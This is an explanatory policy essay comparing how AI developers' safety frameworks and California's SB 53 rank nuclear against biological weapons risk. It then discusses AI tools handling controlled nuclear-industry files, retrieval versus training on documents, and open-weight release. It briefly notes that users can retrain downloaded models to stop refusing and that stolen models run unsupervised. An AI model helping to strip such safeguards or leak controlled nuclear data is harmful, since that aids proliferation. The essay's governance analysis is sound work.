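Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In March 2025, Anthropic added another for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the weapons thresholds in the July version (2026) cover only chemical and biological weapons. Another threshold covers AI that could automate research in fields such as energy and weapons development,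 but Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Models that reach set thresholds in these areas need stronger protections. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in a lower "Research Category", which OpenAI studies but has not set a threshold for. If a model could significantly speed up a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected", OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

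The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has a single threshold for CBRN weapons. It covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe harm. Nuclear weapons therefore formally fall under the same threshold as biological ones, although this does not show how much testing each gets.

#### Why biology comes first

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, explains its priorities. It says that building a nuclear weapon takes a lot of expertise and classified information, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

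The physical barriers are a good reason to think the risk is lower, at least for small groups. The need for classified research explains why OpenAI finds the risk hard to measure, but a risk that a company can't measure may still be large. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable, among other criteria, so secrecy alone could keep a danger in the lower category.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives priority to threats that are both likely and highly damaging, give AI a clear role, fit the historical record and come with little early warning. It puts biological threats with pandemic potential first, partly because AI could supply knowledge and skill that attackers lack. It ranks chemical weapons lower because an attacker would probably need many separate attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. Anthropic also says it concentrated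 on biology at first because of its assessment of the possible consequences.

The report gives no specific reason for leaving out nuclear weapons, but the same criteria would tend to rank them below biology. AI cannot supply the separated material, and building the plants to make it can give other governments early warning.

These arguments apply better to terrorists than to states, because states can build the plants. Yet both companies' lower weapons thresholds are about people with basic technical training, and Anthropic's current policy no longer has the separate threshold for state programmes. Ranking nuclear weapons below biological ones is reasonable for the danger posed by a lone user, but the companies have published much less to support that ranking for a state that already has a nuclear industry.

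The frameworks also concentrate on weapons and have no separate category for enrichment and reprocessing. OpenAI's governance framework comes closest, because its definition of CBRN risk includes help with acquiring or developing weapons-related "materials". But it describes its two higher risk levels entirely in biological and chemical terms, so it gives little indication of how much nuclear help would be too much.

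California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers nuclear weapons. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help to create one, if that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic therefore covers nuclear and radiological threats in a separate framework for complying with the law. When it proposed its own rules to legislators, however, Anthropic listed biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research as the priorities.

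### Tools built for the nuclear industry

Chatbot companies try to keep sensitive nuclear information from their users, but companies selling AI tools to the nuclear industry have to let their models work with controlled files because their customers want this.

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, argue that using AI to write nuclear licensing documents creates a new proliferation risk because the tools need access to sensitive nuclear data. Commercial language models, and the suppliers and software they depend on, have security weaknesses. If access is poorly controlled, states or groups that lack the necessary know-how could acquire it, and governments could fail in their duty to keep nuclear technology peaceful. Guerra and Khlaaf also object on safety grounds. Engineers come to understand a plant by working out and explaining why it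 is safe, so handing the writing to AI could defeat the purpose of licensing.

The security concern is reasonable, but its seriousness depends on which files the tool can access. Most current licensing tools handle reactors, so a leak would usually expose controlled information in the less restricted category. A tool connected to the records of an enrichment or reprocessing plant could expose much more. Internal files can also be more useful than finished drawings, because they may record failed tests and, unlike Khan's plans, the reasons for design choices.

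Laboratories and developers have mostly answered the safety objection. The Microsoft tool that Idaho National Laboratory uses compiles documents without doing the underlying analysis, and an expert reviewed the draft that Everstar's tool produced. Human review can catch a mistake in a document, but preventing the tool from exposing the files it worked from requires separation.

Classified work is kept physically separate. Anthropic offers a government version of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud services, where users need a security clearance and must connect from approved locations through isolated, government-accredited networks. Anthropic does not require its blocking classifiers there, so protection depends on controlling who can use the system and what information can leave it, with much less filtering of the answers.

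Most controlled reactor technology is unclassified, and its owners have more choice about where to run AI software. Some run it on their own computers. Pacific Gas and Electric, for example, installed an AI document-search tool from the company Atomic Canyon on site at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Others rent cloud services that restrict which staff can reach the data. Under Part 810, the owner has to consider everyone who might see the technology, including foreign engineers at the software supplier.

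The design of the tool matters as much as its location. A retrieval system keeps the documents in a separate store and passes relevant passages to the model when someone asks a question. It can check that person's permissions first, and the owner can later remove a document. If the company instead trains the model on the documents, their contents can become part of the model. The company then cannot reliably give one employee an answer and withhold it from another. A company with both reactor and reprocessing records would be wise to keep the reprocessing records out of any model that its whole staff can use.

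Dividing an archive by clearance, nationality and subject makes AI tools less useful, because much of their value comes from connecting information across departments and decades. Anthropic promotes Claude's ability to use fifty years of Department of Energy research to find patterns that people may have missed. Claude would miss some of those patterns if the archive were divided.

### When people can download the model

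The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve its classifiers after a mistake. A developer loses these options once it publishes a model's weights. It can't see the conversations or take the model back, and users can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses.

The developer therefore has to act before release. It can test the model and keep the weights private if the results are worrying, or it can leave sensitive material out of the training data. Leaving material out may work better for nuclear weapons than for some other subjects, because governments already keep much of the most dangerous information secret. It is harder to do for the fuel cycle, because reactor engineers and people interested in enrichment use the same textbooks and journals.

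Filtering training data limits only what a model learns in training. The agent for Argonne's reactor software performed well once its developers gave it the manuals, and an open model could similarly use documents that its user supplies. Restricted records therefore need protection even if every developer filters its training data carefully.

Someone who steals a closed model can run it without supervision. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes security meant to keep most criminals from stealing the weights of its more capable models, but it explicitly excludes attackers backed by a state. This limit is easier to defend when the main worry is a small group making a biological weapon than in the nuclear case, where a state has the most to gain from a stolen model.

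Open models also limit what a closed model's refusal achieves. If an open model can answer equally well, the refusal only delays a determined user until they switch. Classifiers on hosted models matter most for abilities that open models do not yet have.

Open weights have a security benefit for legitimate users. A utility or a safeguards agency can run a downloaded model on computers with no outside connection, so its controlled files never reach an AI company. A state with a secret programme could do the same, and no provider would be able to notice.
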